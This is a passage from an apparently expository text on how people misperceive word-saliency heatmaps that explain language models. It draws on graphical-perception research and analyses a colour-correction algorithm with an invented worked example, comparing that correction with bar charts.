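Jacovi and colleagues borrow an explanation from psychology, where some experiments have linked assimilation to looking at the whole of something and contrast to looking at its details. A reader who sees "New York" as a unit may spread the importance of "New" over the whole name, while one who compares "York" with "since" treats them as separate details and notices the difference. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

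The results with SHAP values were different. Only right neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect, so the colour of "York" could now influence the rating of "New". The effect was assimilation when the rated word had low saliency and contrast when it had medium saliency.

Jacovi and colleagues report a difference between left and right neighbours in both experiments, but the side that mattered more changed from one experiment to the other. This makes their suggestion that reading direction plays a part less convincing. The smaller number of participants and the relationships between neighbouring SHAP values may both have contributed to the change.

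The individual results also vary in strength. With random saliencies, the p-values were 0.002 for unrelated left neighbours, 0.038 for left neighbours in the same phrase and 0.049 for unrelated right neighbours. Only the first is below 0.0125, the significance level required by a strict correction for running four tests. The result for left neighbours in the same phrase also depends on the definition of a phrase. Its p-value rose to 0.082 when Jacovi and colleagues used a different measure of how strongly words occur together, but fell to 0.015 when they kept the original measure and loosened the threshold.

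Neighbouring colours can evidently affect ratings, but these results don't let a designer reliably predict which neighbour will matter or whether it will raise or lower the rating. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. Giving "New York" one score would remove any effect of "New" on "York", but it would not prevent contrast with an unrelated word like "since".

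### How large the distortions are

A word's own saliency has by far the largest effect on its rating. In the Wikipedia experiment with random saliencies, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the word's predicted importance by between 5 and 6.5 points on the latent scale. The estimates for left neighbours in the same phrase spanned about 1 point in total, and those for unrelated neighbours spanned less. By this rough comparison, even a large change in a neighbour's colour had no more effect than a change of about 0.1 in the word's own saliency.

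With SHAP values, the influence of neighbouring words appears larger relative to that of a word's own saliency. The same increase in a word's own saliency raised its perceived importance by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the right neighbour, while the estimates for right neighbours in the same phrase spanned about 2.5 points. But these figures are much less certain because they come from only 36 people and only from words in phrases.

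A small distortion will rarely make a pale word look more important than a bright red one. It matters most when two words have nearly the same saliency, as "Thanks" and "Don" did in the earlier example, because it can determine which one seems more important.

People also differed widely in every experiment. In the first English experiment, the model fitted almost a separate starting point for each participant (48.1 effective degrees of freedom out of a possible 49) and almost a separate response to colour. The other experiments gave similar results. The curves for word length or practice therefore describe an average across readers who used the rating scale in very different ways.

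With integrated gradients, the effect of colour also differed significantly between sentences, unlike in the first experiment. Something about the sentences or their scores that Schuff and colleagues did not measure must have influenced how much people relied on the colours.

### Is it a mistake to discount a red full stop?

The participant who gave a low rating to a bright red full stop had seen the colour but didn't see why punctuation would matter. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the reader is trying to find out. The rating was too low as a report of what the display showed. But the question was how important the participant thought the full stop had been to the model. Explanations can be unfaithful, so a reader who finds a score implausible may have good reason to doubt it. In this experiment the doubt was justified, because the colours were random and no model had produced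 them.

But the doubt rested on what matters to people, which is poor evidence of what matters to a model, as the name "charles" in the question-sorting example showed. A reader who discounts every surprising score will mostly use the heatmap to confirm what they already believed. It would be better to try the erasure test described earlier.

Some tasks do require readers to use their own expectations. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), for example, studied how people judge whether the highlighted parts of a photograph capture a given object. Such a judgement can reveal that a model is relying on the wrong part of the photograph. But readers still have to perceive what the display highlights before they can compare it with what they expected.

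The evidence that people generally discount punctuation is also weaker than the comment suggests. If they did, grammatical role should have had an effect in the first English experiment, but Schuff and colleagues detected none. In German, 26 of the 33 other grammatical roles had higher estimates than punctuation, but most of the differences were not individually significant. Articles such as "the" had estimates about as low as those for punctuation. The overlap between punctuation and one-character words may hide part of the effect. Even so, the ratings of emotional words, numbers and time expressions are better evidence that beliefs distort readings.

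### Is it a mistake to judge a colour by its sentence?

Another participant rated "Best" in "Best Electrician in Florence" at 2 because its light pink was weaker than the reds behind the other words. Suppose "Best" had a saliency of 0.3 both there and in a second sentence where every other word was nearly white. The participant would presumably have rated it higher in the second sentence, whereas someone who judged colours against a fixed scale would give it the same rating in both.

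Whether readers should judge colours relative to others in the same sentence depends on how the designer scaled the scores. Some displays might scale each sentence separately, so that its most important word always has a saliency of 1. A saliency of 0.3 can then stand for a large attribution score in one sentence and a small one in another, so only comparisons within a sentence are meaningful. Jacovi and colleagues instead divided all their SHAP values by the same number. Equal colours therefore stood for equal scores throughout the collection, and someone who judged each sentence by itself would have lost that information.

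Even with a common scale, the question "How important was this word to the model?" is ambiguous, because a reader could reasonably take importance to mean either the size of a word's score or its share of the total. Integrated gradients scores add up to the total change in the output from the baseline, so a score of 0.2 is most of the change in a sentence where the total is 0.25, but only a fifth of it where the total is 1. Schuff and colleagues show that people judged colours partly in relation to each other, but that doesn't prove those people misunderstood the explanation.

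Relative reading is also harmless for some purposes. The effect of saliency rank exaggerates the differences between words in a sentence, raising the ratings of the reddest and lowering those of the palest, but it doesn't change their order. Word length can change the order, because readers may rate a long word above a slightly redder short one. Word length is therefore a bigger problem than relative reading for someone who only wants to find the most influential word in a single review.

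Judging a word relative to the rest of its sentence becomes a problem when a developer compares sentences. For example, a developer might search hundreds of reviews for those in which a customer's name influenced the verdict. They could overlook the name where another word is redder and overestimate its importance where the rest of the sentence is pale. The contrast effect of neighbouring words is harder to defend in any setting. If "York" seems less important because "since" is bright red, the reader has compared it with whichever word happened to be next to it, rather than with a fixed scale or the whole sentence.

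## Colour and bar length as ways of showing a number

A heatmap and a bar chart can show the same saliencies, but people don't read numbers equally well from colours and bars. Statisticians and mapmakers studied this problem long before word heatmaps were used to explain models. Their findings suggest that replacing the colours with bars should remove some distortions in word heatmaps, such as the effect of word length, but not others.

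### Position, length, area and colour

Two statisticians at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, listed ten visual judgements that people make when they read numbers from a graph. They ranked these from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale, such as the tops of bars that stand on the same line
2. position along identical scales that don't line up
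3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and colour saturation

A word heatmap shows saliency through colour saturation, which is last in Cleveland and McGill's ranking of how accurately people read values shown in different ways. Readers of a bar chart mainly compare the positions of the bar tops, though Cleveland and McGill think length and area probably also play a part. If a long sentence runs over two lines, each with its own row of bars, readers comparing words on different lines have to judge positions on scales that aren't aligned, a task that is second in the ranking.

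The ranking was a hypothesis, and Cleveland and McGill tested only parts of it. In one experiment, they analysed the answers of 51 people who each saw 50 bar charts. Each chart had two marked bars, or pieces of bars, and people estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In some charts, both stood on the same baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others, both were upper pieces of stacked bars, which start at different heights, so people had to compare lengths.

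The typical error was about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points when people judged by position and 5 to 6.5 when they judged by length. These figures are converted from the logarithmic scale that Cleveland and McGill used. Errors of more than about 16 points were 5.3 times as frequent for length as for position. Another experiment compared bar charts with pie charts, which people read mainly by angle, and the typical error was about 2 points for bars and 4 for pies.

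Position judgements were most accurate when the two bars were side by side and less accurate when they were several centimetres apart. On a word display, "Thanks" should therefore be easier to compare with "Don" than with a word at the other end of a long sentence.

Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk, with 50 people judging each chart. The original judgements ranked in the same order, although people judged length more accurately than in the laboratory. Heer and Bostock also added circles of different areas, which people judged less accurately than bars on a common baseline. *An experiment in graphical perception*, which compared six basic judgements, likewise found position the most accurate and area the least.

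These experiments give good evidence that position is easier to read than length or area, at least on average. Davis, Pu and colleagues repeated Cleveland and McGill's comparison task and argue that an average ranking can hide differences in how well individuals read each type of chart.

The evidence for putting colour saturation last is weaker. Cleveland and McGill did not test it, and neither did Heer and Bostock in their version of the task. Mittelstädt (2015), in *Methods for Effective Color Encoding and the Compensation of Contrast Effects*, calls colour one of the most effective ways to show information, because people notice colour differences before they consciously search for them. He argues that its effectiveness depends on the task. A bright red word may be quicker to find on a crowded page than a tall bar, even if the word's exact saliency is harder to judge.

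Many uses of a display of word saliencies don't require exact values. People in both percentage experiments almost always knew which of two marked values was smaller. Cleveland and McGill counted four mistakes in this part of the task, and Heer and Bostock counted 14 in 3,481 responses. But the closest pair in the original experiment differed by 17%, so we can learn little from these results about words with nearly equal saliencies.

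### Why the same pink can look different

How a colour looks depends on the colours around it. A grey patch, for example, looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, even to someone who knows about the illusion. Mittelstädt explains that our visual system exaggerates contrasts to detect edges and shapes. He cites a 1988 study by Ware in which such effects caused errors of up to 20% in reading values from colours.

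A medium-pink "York" might therefore look paler next to a bright red "since", which fits the contrast effect that Jacovi and colleagues found. However, the white gaps between words could weaken the illusion because every word is partly surrounded by the same white. Colour contrast can't explain why a bright red "New" sometimes made "York" seem *more* important.

The size of a coloured area can also mislead readers. Cleveland and McGill describe a map of the United States that gives states with higher murder rates darker shading. The total amount of black in a state is proportional to its murder rate multiplied by its area, so Texas dominates the map and Rhode Island is hard to see. They thought this distortion was obvious from the map and did not measure it.

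Word heatmaps have the same problem when every letter has the same width:

total colour = saliency × number of letters

At a saliency of 0.5, "Thanks" has a total colour of 3 (six letters times 0.5) and "Don" has 1.5. "Don" would need a saliency of 1 to match "Thanks". If readers judged importance by total colour alone, word length would affect their ratings about as much as saliency does, and it evidently doesn't. But even a slight tendency to judge by total colour would make long words seem more important than short words with the same saliency.

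Readers may find it hard to ignore the difference in size between the coloured boxes. Heer and Bostock also asked people to compare the areas of rectangles and found that they did worst with pairs of squares, probably because people estimate area by comparing the sides. The boxes in a line of text all have the same height, so the difference in width between "Thanks" and "Don" is easy to see.

A third difficulty is the lack of a visible maximum, which Schuff and colleagues think discourages people from giving very high ratings. A colour key running from white to pure red would show the maximum. Mittelstädt's participants had such a key above the display when they read values from colours.

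A key wouldn't make the colours easy to read, though. Mittelstädt adjusted his colour scales so that equal steps in the data would look equally large. Schuff and colleagues set the saturation number equal to the saliency, and equal steps in that number may not look equal. Colours also vary between screens and with the light in a room, whereas a bar takes up the same share of a chart's height on any screen. Heer and Bostock point out that researchers can't control screens or lighting in online experiments.

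### What a bar adds, and its own weaknesses

Bars remove the difference in area between "Thanks" and "Don" only if they all have the same width. If each bar were as wide as its word, longer words would again have more colour.

The fixed end points of 0 and 1 help too. Cleveland and McGill explain the benefit of a visible top with a rule from the psychology of perception called Weber's law. If *x* is the length of an object, the smallest difference in length that people can reliably notice is

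*d*(*x*) = *k* × *x*

where *k* is a constant. The longer two bars are, the more they must differ before anyone notices.

Suppose two words have saliencies of 0.90 and 0.95, and *k* is 0.1 (an invented value). People need a difference of about 0.09 to tell bars of this length apart, so they will miss the actual difference of 0.05. But if the chart shows the top of the scale, they can notice the difference from the empty spaces above the bars, because one space (0.10) is twice as long as the other (0.05).

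The frame helps most near the top of the scale. For saliencies of 0.50 and 0.55, the filled parts differ in length by only about a tenth, and so do the empty parts, so the empty part adds little. Near the bottom, the bars are short, so small differences are already easy to see.

A bar chart's main drawback is that it separates the scores from the text. Readers have to match each bar to its word and keep both in mind, which may be tedious in a long passage. Bars can also mislead when they show averages. Newman and Scholl (2012), in *Bar graphs depicting averages are perceptually misinterpreted*, showed people a bar whose top marked an average and asked how likely a particular value was to belong to the underlying data. People judged values inside the bar to be more likely than values the same distance above its top, as if the bar contained the data. This is called the within-the-bar bias.

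The bias doesn't directly affect a chart in which each bar shows one word's score, because there is no underlying set of values to misjudge. It could matter if bars showed the average importance of "service" across a thousand reviews, because readers might overestimate how often the word scored below its average. A dot marking the average should avoid this problem because it doesn't fill the space below it. Cleveland and McGill also preferred dots to bars, but for other reasons.

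### Enlarging circles on maps

Instead of changing the format, a designer can keep it and adjust what it shows to offset a known misreading. Mapmakers have done this with circles whose areas stand for quantities such as the populations of cities. People tend to underestimate how much larger the big circles are. A lecture in the University of Washington's *CSE442 Perception* gives a formula for this from a 1971 study by the cartographer Flannery:

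*S* = 0.98 × *A*^0.87

Here *A* is the actual area of a circle and *S* is how large it seems. The formula is an example of the power law, which relates the physical size of something to how strong it seems. People would judge ratios correctly if the exponent were 1, but with an exponent of 0.87, a circle with ten times the area of another seems only about 7.4 times as large.

A mapmaker can correct for this by reversing the formula. For perceived size to be proportional to a value *v*, the area must be proportional to *v* raised to the power 1/0.87, or about 1.15. A city with ten times the population of another would get a circle with about 14 times the area, which should look ten times as large.

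The correction assumes that readers share the same exponent. Cleveland and McGill object that exponents differ between people, and note that estimates also depend on how researchers word the instructions. The table illustrates this with three imaginary readers comparing cities whose populations differ by a factor of ten.

| Reader's exponent | Ratio seen with plain circles | Ratio seen with enlarged circles |
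|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.87 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

The correction is exactly right for the reader with an exponent of 0.87 and helps the one with 0.70 a little. But it misleads the third reader, who had judged the plain circles correctly. Whether it helps a group overall depends on how widely the exponents vary, which the average formula doesn't show.

Even a perfect correction for the average reader would leave random errors. Someone who overestimates one circle and underestimates the next may have no overall bias and still read every circle badly. According to the University of Washington lecture, the power law predicts bias but not necessarily accuracy. Cleveland and McGill therefore preferred to replace displays that people read poorly. For the murder map, they proposed putting a small framed bar on each state, so that Texas and Rhode Island would get symbols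 of the same size.

### Compensating for colour contrast

Correcting for colour contrast is harder because the error depends on the surrounding colours. Mittelstädt, Stoffel and Keim (2014), in *Methods for Compensating Contrast Effects in Information Visualization*, developed an algorithm that adjusts the colours of a finished picture. A model of human vision predicts how each point will look in its surroundings, and the algorithm then shifts the colour in the opposite direction:

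new colour = current colour − (predicted appearance − intended appearance)

Suppose a patch should appear to have a saturation of 0.50, but the model predicts that its surroundings will make it look like 0.45. The algorithm raises the patch to 0.50 − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.55. This changes how the neighbouring patches look, so the algorithm repeats the calculation many times until the predicted errors across the whole picture are small. It can also change background colours that carry no data.

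Mittelstädt and colleagues report that compensation doubled people's accuracy in comparing and estimating values shown by colour. They ran two experiments, and Mittelstädt's dissertation shows that the first gave much weaker results. Participants saw a row of coloured cells representing electricity use over time, and drew a line to show how high they thought each value was. The monitor was calibrated and the lighting controlled.

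Twenty people, divided between four colour scales, did this task with and without compensation. The typical error was smaller with compensation for every colour scale, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With so few people per scale, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The reported doubling must therefore come from the second experiment, and the benefit may depend on the task.

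The choice of colour scale made a clearer difference in the first experiment. Compared with scales that varied only in lightness, only in saturation or only in hue, a scale that changed hue as it grew brighter led to significantly smaller errors. Since the usual red heatmap varies only in saturation, a different colour scale might be a simpler remedy than computed compensation. But in a scale with several hues, some attract more attention than others, and readers can't easily tell without a key whether green means more than blue.

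Another 20 people did the task without contrast compensation, to test the vision model. Its predictions differed from a participant's answers about as much as two participants' answers differed from each other. This suggests that the model approximated an average reader reasonably well, but also that readers varied considerably. In *Efficient Contrast Effect Compensation with Personalized Perception Models* (2015), Mittelstädt and Keim later found that people differed significantly in how they perceived contrast, and that compensation tailored to each person worked better than the original version.

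The case for computed compensation is stronger than for enlarged circles, because people's readings improved in at least some tests. However, the algorithm corrects only for the way the eye processes colour. Mittelstädt deliberately left out errors of interpretation, for which he had no suitable model, so the algorithm wouldn't help someone who sees a bright red full stop correctly and then dismisses it.

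### What bars should change in a word display

If long words seem more important because they have more colour behind them, bars of equal width should remove the effect of word length. They should also remove any illusion caused by neighbouring colours, because they are all the same colour. Neighbouring words might still have some effect, because a reader can compare a short bar with the tall one next to it, and someone who sees "New York" as one unit may let the bar for "New" influence their judgement of "York".

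The prediction for relative reading is less certain. Schuff and colleagues expected bars to reduce the effect of saliency rank, since readers could judge each bar against the fixed end points instead of the other words. But bars also make it easier to rank the words in a sentence, so readers who see importance as relative to the rest of the sentence may still judge it that way, but more precisely.

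Ratings rise with practice. If this happens because people are learning how pale or red the colours can get, the rise should be smaller with bars, which show the full range from the first sentence. Bars can't remove a rise that comes from people gradually settling on how to use the seven rating categories.

Using bars instead of colour will probably not remove the effects of sentiment and grammatical role, because these seem to come from beliefs about which words ought to matter. Most of the variation between generous and cautious raters will probably remain too.

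## Adjusting the displayed scores to offset predicted misperception

A designer who wants to keep the heatmap can use Schuff and colleagues' colour correction. It makes each word's colour stronger or paler until the ordinal GAMM from the first English experiment predicts that readers will perceive an importance close to a target.

A word's target is the predicted importance of its original saliency in the reference context. If *u*(*s*, *x*) is the prediction for saliency *s* in context *x*, the correction looks for a new saliency, *s*_corr, such that

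*u*(*s*_corr, *x*) = *u*(*s*_orig, *x*_ref)

Two words with the same original saliency, such as "Thanks" and "Don", always have the same target, whatever their length or sentiment.

### The algorithm step by step

If words didn't affect each other, the algorithm could solve this equation for each word separately. But the prediction for a word depends partly on its saliency rank, so making "Thanks" paler can move "Don" up a rank and make it seem more important. Schuff and colleagues therefore adjust the words in turn, a little at a time, and go through the sentence repeatedly:

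```
set s_corr = s_orig for every word
for each round k = 1, 2, ..., n:
    for each word in the sentence:
        p      = average prediction for s_corr in the word's actual context
        p_ref  = average prediction for s_orig in the reference context
        b      = p − p_ref
        s_corr = s_corr − α · (1 − (k − 1)/n)² · sgn(b)
        if s_corr is below 0, set it to 0; if it is above 1, set it to 1
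```

Both predictions are averages over all participants and sentences, as in the earlier definition. If every prediction had been based on a single participant and sentence, the correction would have reflected the habits of an arbitrary person.

The bias score *b* has a slightly different role here than in the earlier definition. At the start, both predictions use the same saliency, so *b* is the ordinary bias score. After that, *p* changes with the colour while *p_ref* stays fixed, so *b* measures how far the word still is from its target.

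The function sgn(*b*) is 1 if *b* is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. An over-perceived word therefore becomes paler and an under-perceived one becomes redder. The step size depends only on the round, shrinking from α in the first to α/*n*² in the last. A word may overshoot its target and come back several times.

### A three-word example

Suppose the sentence is "Wonderful food!", with the exclamation mark counting as a word, and the original saliencies are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20. The real model has many curves, but an invented rule is enough to show how the algorithm works:

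predicted importance = 10 × saliency + word bonus + rank bonus

"Wonderful" is long and positive, so its word bonus is 2.0. The word bonus is 0.8 for "food" and 0.3 for the exclamation mark. The reddest word in the sentence gets a rank bonus of 1.0, the middle one gets 0.5 and the palest gets nothing. In the reference context, the two bonuses add up to 1.5, so the targets are 6.5, 6.0 and 3.5.

With three rounds and α = 0.09, the steps are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01.

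| Round | Word | Saliency | Prediction | Target | Bias score | New saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wonderful | 0.50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | food | 0.45 | 6.3 | 6.0 | +0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1 | ! | 0.20 | 2.3 | 3.5 | −1.2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | Wonderful | 0.41 | 7.1 | 6.5 | +0.6 | 0.37 |
| 2 | food | 0.36 | 4.9 | 6.0 | −1.1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | ! | 0.29 | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Wonderful | 0.37 | 6.2 | 6.5 | −0.3 | 0.38 |
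| 3 | food | 0.40 | 5.8 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | ! | 0.33 | 3.6 | 3.5 | +0.1 | 0.32 |

The second row shows why the algorithm has to adjust the words repeatedly. At first, "food" has a prediction of 5.8 and is slightly under-perceived. But by the time the algorithm reaches "food", "Wonderful" has dropped to 0.41, which makes "food" the reddest word and raises its prediction to 6.3. The algorithm therefore makes "food" paler, then reverses this mistaken change in the next round.

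All three bias scores would be zero at saliencies of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.32, so even three rounds come close. However, an exact solution doesn't always exist. Suppose the word bonus for "food" were 1.3. If "food" were the reddest word, it would need a saliency of 0.37 and "Wonderful" would need 0.40, which would make "Wonderful" redder. If "Wonderful" were the reddest, it would need 0.35 and "food" would need 0.42, which would make "food" redder. The two words would keep changing places, and some bias would remain however many rounds the algorithm ran.

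"Wonderful" was redder than "food" in the original heatmap but is paler than "food" in the corrected one. The predicted impressions are still in the right order, at 6.3 for "Wonderful" and 5.9 for "food".

### How far a word can move

A word moves furthest if its bias score never changes sign. Its total movement is then the sum of all the steps:

α × (1² + 2² + … + *n*²) / *n*² = α(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1) / (6*n*)

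For the three rounds above, this is 0.09 × 28/18 = 0.14. With 100 rounds, as in the example Schuff and colleagues trace in full, the maximum is about 33.8α.

The value of α therefore limits how strong a correction can be. If it were 0.01, no word could move by more than 0.34, and the correction might run out of steps before a badly misperceived word reached its target. At 0.03 or more, any word could move from white to pure red. Schuff and colleagues' paper does not give α, so its text alone doesn't show whether this limit ever affected a correction.

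### The word that sets the standard

To choose a reference context, Schuff and colleagues drew 10,001 random combinations of word and sentence properties, taking each property's value from the range or set observed in their data. They predicted the importance of every combination at a saliency of 0.5 and chose the one with the median prediction. They wanted a neutral reference because one with a very high predicted importance would make the algorithm redden almost every word.

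The procedure selected a strange word. It has 24.6 characters and stands near the start of a 4.1-word sentence, shown to the participant roughly 130th out of 150. It begins with a capital letter, has the grammatical role that typically links parts of a name, and has a strongly negative sentiment of −0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its saliency rank of 0.11 is impossible in a four-word sentence, where even the reddest word has a rank of 1/4.

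Schuff and colleagues argue that fractional values do no harm, because the reference is an arbitrary but neutral point of comparison. This would be a complete answer if the effects of all the properties were additive, because the reference context would then contribute the same constant to every target. A bizarre reference word would work as well as an ordinary one, as long as its constant was moderate.

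But in the first English experiment, the effect of saliency itself depended on word length, word frequency, sentence length and display index, so the reference word also determines how steeply the targets rise from pale words to red ones. Schuff and colleagues checked that the reference word's predicted importance was moderate at a saliency of 0.5, but it could be unusually high or low at 0.1 or 0.9.

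Word length is a particular concern because Schuff and colleagues removed all words of 20 or more characters before fitting the model, so a prediction for 24.6 characters extrapolates beyond the data. The random combinations covered lengths from 1 to 37 characters. If the draws were uniform, nearly half of the candidates had 20 or more characters, although such words accounted for only 8 of the 7,500 ratings. The median of these candidates may be far from the median of real words.

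A simpler choice would be to calculate the prediction for every word in the 150 sentences at each saliency and use the median as the target. Before correction, about half of the real words would then count as over-perceived and half as under-perceived. The published reference doesn't guarantee this balance, so the correction could make a typical heatmap redder or paler overall.

### What "removed bias" measures

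Schuff and colleagues illustrate the correction with 18 sentences and report the percentage of the bias it removed from each. It removed about 93% on average, and 100% for six sentences, including "Not impressed." and "Great Manicure". The two lowest figures were 76.3% for the single word "Rubbish" and 80.7% for "They are especially rude to women."

These percentages compare the bias the model predicts before and after the correction, and calculating them doesn't require anyone to look at a corrected heatmap. In the "Wonderful food!" example, the absolute values of the bias scores add up to 2.9 before the correction and 0.3 after it, so the algorithm removes about 90% of the predicted bias, even though the rule behind the predictions is invented. A high percentage shows that the algorithm found saliency scores for which the model predicts little bias, and it would be just as high if the model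 were wrong about how people read heatmaps.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how large the bias was originally. Removing all of a bias score of 0.1 would hardly change anyone's ratings and would matter much less than removing three quarters of a score of 2. The published examples show bias through colour, but Schuff and colleagues scaled the colours separately for each sentence, so a deep red in one sentence can represent a smaller bias than a pale red in another.

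In a review that reads "many thanks 2scompany …", the model predicts that people will overrate "thanks" and underrate everything else, especially the dots. Over 100 rounds, the correction therefore makes "thanks" paler and the other three redder. This fits the earlier results, which suggest that people overrate a positive word among neutral ones and underrate a punctuation mark with a small coloured area.

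### Scores that can't move any further

The algorithm can't make a word paler than white or redder than pure red. Under the invented rule, an exclamation mark with an original saliency of 1 has a target of 11.5, but its prediction reaches only 11.3 even when it is the reddest word, shown in pure red. If "Wonderful" had a saliency of 0 and the lowest rank, its prediction would be 2.0 and its target 1.5, so readers would still be predicted to overestimate its importance.

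The limits are a likely reason for the 76.3% figure for "Rubbish", though a value of α that was too small could also explain the remaining bias. Competition over ranks can't explain it, because the sentence has only one word.

A designer could leave room for corrections by first rescaling the original scores to a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. But this would make the differences between words harder to see and give every word without influence a pink background. The published correction can also colour such words if the model predicts that people will underrate them. Colouring a word without influence could be worse than a small error elsewhere on the scale, since some participants treated a white background as different in kind from the palest pink.

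The algorithm may also shift a word's perceived importance in the wrong direction near the top of the saliency scale. It always adds colour to an under-perceived word, which helps only if more colour makes the word seem more important. In the English experiment, predicted importance rose steadily with saliency except at values around 1. Developers would most want the correction to work on strongly coloured words that people underrate, such as a bright red full stop.

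### From random scores to real ones

Schuff and colleagues fitted the model to ratings of random saliency scores, but a designer would apply the correction to scores from a real explanation method. If a property affects how people read random heatmaps but not real ones, correcting for it will introduce a new bias.

For example, the correction adds colour in longer sentences to offset an effect that was not significant with integrated gradients scores. If the effect is absent with these scores, the added colour will make words in long sentences seem too important.

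Applying the correction to another language is even riskier. The English model would predict less over-perception for a fifteen-letter German word than for an eight-letter one and give it more colour, even though German speakers tended to rate such long words higher. Schuff and colleagues urge researchers to check whether the original findings hold for a new audience. A reliable correction would probably require collecting thousands of new ratings and fitting a new model.

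The model also leaves out the effect of neighbouring colours that Jacovi and colleagues found, even though the correction changes those colours. If the algorithm makes "since" redder to offset how readers misperceive that word, "York" may seem less important. The algorithm accounts for changes in rank but not for contrast between adjacent words.

The display index is one of the model's inputs, so the software has to track how many heatmaps a person has already seen. Ratings rose with practice and the reference word appears late in the series, so, other things being equal, the correction will use stronger colours for a person's first heatmaps than for later ones. Someone who returned to the first review at the end of a session could find it paler than before, although its scores had not changed.

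### One correction for every reader

Participants differed widely in their starting points and slopes for saliency, but the correction averages over all 50 people, so it suits only the typical reader.

Suppose a word has a bias score of +1.0, and the typical reader's perceived importance rises by 10 points on the latent scale as saliency goes from 0 to 1. The correction lowers the word's saliency by 0.10, which removes the bias for that reader. For a reader who responds half as strongly to colour, the same change lowers perceived importance by 0.5, so half of the bias remains. For one who responds twice as strongly, it lowers perceived importance by 2.0, so the word is now under-perceived by 1.0.

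Schuff and colleagues propose adapting the correction to individuals. They suspect that belief-based biases, such as the effect of sentiment, vary more between people than visual biases do. They suggest that in future work the software could estimate each user's starting point and slope during use. Work on colour contrast supports the general idea, since compensation tailored to individual viewers performed better than a common version.

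However, the personal terms in the current model would not capture differences in belief. A generous rater's high starting point raises both *p* and *p_ref* by the same amount, so it cancels in their difference. The slope for saliency cancels too, as long as both predictions use the same saliency. The model therefore assigns the same initial bias to everyone, and its personal slopes affect only how much colour it takes to remove that bias. To adapt to someone who is unusually swayed by emotional words, the model would need a personal slope for sentiment.

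Estimating such a slope requires ratings from the person who will read the explanations. A developer might agree to rate a few dozen words before starting a long audit, but someone who sees a single explanation of a loan decision can't provide those ratings.

### Does a corrected heatmap misreport the explanation?

A critic could object that colour correction falsifies the explanation, because a heatmap is supposed to show the scores that an explanation method computed, and a corrected heatmap shows different ones. In the "Wonderful food!" example, the method gave "Wonderful" the highest score, but the corrected display gives "food" the strongest colour. A careful reader who compares the two colours will wrongly conclude that "food" scored higher.

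The defence of this correction is that readers use a heatmap to form an impression of the scores, so a display that misleads them has failed even if every colour follows the formula. The correction is meant to make equal scores seem equally important, which the plain heatmap fails to do for "Thanks" and "Don". On this view, designers should judge the colours, like a mapmaker's enlarged circles, by what readers understand from them.

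A plain heatmap also depends on the designer's choices about how to scale the scores, which colour to use and how saturation increases with saliency. A different formula would give the same scores different shades, and that alone wouldn't make it dishonest. But an ordinary formula gives a score the same colour wherever it appears, so readers can use a colour key to interpret it. They can't do this with the corrected colours, because the same pink stands for one score behind "Thanks" and another behind "Don".

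Adjusting the scores makes a heatmap's colours less accurate, which matters most to people who check explanations closely. An auditor might compare the colour of a customer's name across hundreds of reviews, or check the colours against the numbers in a data file. Auditors like this don't rely on a quick impression, so improving that impression is a weak reason to adjust the scores. It is a stronger reason for someone who glances at a heatmap to see which words mattered, provided the correction has been shown to improve such impressions. If the predictions of how people misread the colours are wrong, both the colours and the impressions are inaccurate.

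A designer can reduce the problem by saying that the colours are adjusted and offering the original scores on request. But readers who know about the adjustment might try to undo it in their heads. Researchers could test this by showing corrected heatmaps to two groups, telling only one of them about the correction, and comparing their ratings.

Design changes such as coloured boxes of equal width or a colour key can correct some misreadings without altering the scores. Where these changes are enough, there is little reason to adjust the colours. Such design changes can't correct biases that come from readers' beliefs, but making a colour stronger or paler may not correct those either.

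### Agreement with scores and agreement with people

Colour correction is meant to make readers' impressions match the attribution scores. It is easy to confuse with methods that compare explanations with human judgement, because both use data from people and are meant to bring explanations closer to human understanding. However, those methods measure whether the scores match what people consider important or look at.

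Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, built a benchmark for images and text. They asked several people to mark the important parts of each input, combined the marks into an "attention mask" and compared the masks with models' saliency explanations. If a sentiment model relied on a full stop, a correct explanation would give it a high score, but would match the mask poorly because annotators would be unlikely to mark the full stop. A colour correction, by contrast, succeeds if it makes readers notice that high score.

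Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues (2024) report a similar comparison for FovEx, which explains image models by imitating how human vision concentrates on one small area at a time. Its saliency maps matched where people looked 14% better than those of RISE and 203% better than those of gradCAM, two older methods. Panda and colleagues see this as reason for confidence that FovEx can narrow the gap in interpretation between people and machines. But a map that highlights where people look can still mislead them about how high its scores are.

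*Shared Interest* addresses a concern similar to that of Schuff and colleagues, that analysts who look at heatmaps one by one have to rely on their own perception and prior beliefs. It measures how well a model's saliencies match human annotations, so analysts can look for patterns across many inputs. Disagreement with the annotations can itself be useful, because a poor match could lead analysts to a word like "charles" without their having to judge its colour. The calculation avoids visual errors, but it needs annotations and can't show whether a reader would interpret a particular heatmap correctly.

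Another alternative is to describe the scores in words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* compared heatmaps with two kinds of written description, one produced by a search procedure and the other by OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. People rated GPT-3.5's descriptions highest by far. These descriptions were plausible and drew on common sense, but they did not report the numbers faithfully. Written descriptions would avoid the effects of coloured area and contrast, but GPT-3.5's introduced errors that readers could not see.

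## Corrected heatmaps and bar charts tested against plain heatmaps

The 93% reduction in bias from colour correction on the example sentences was only a prediction. Schuff and colleagues tested colour correction and bar charts on readers in their third experiment, which used integrated gradients scores. Bar charts removed the effect of word length. The evidence for colour correction is much weaker, and corrected heatmaps may have done worse than plain ones in some respects.

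### How the comparison worked

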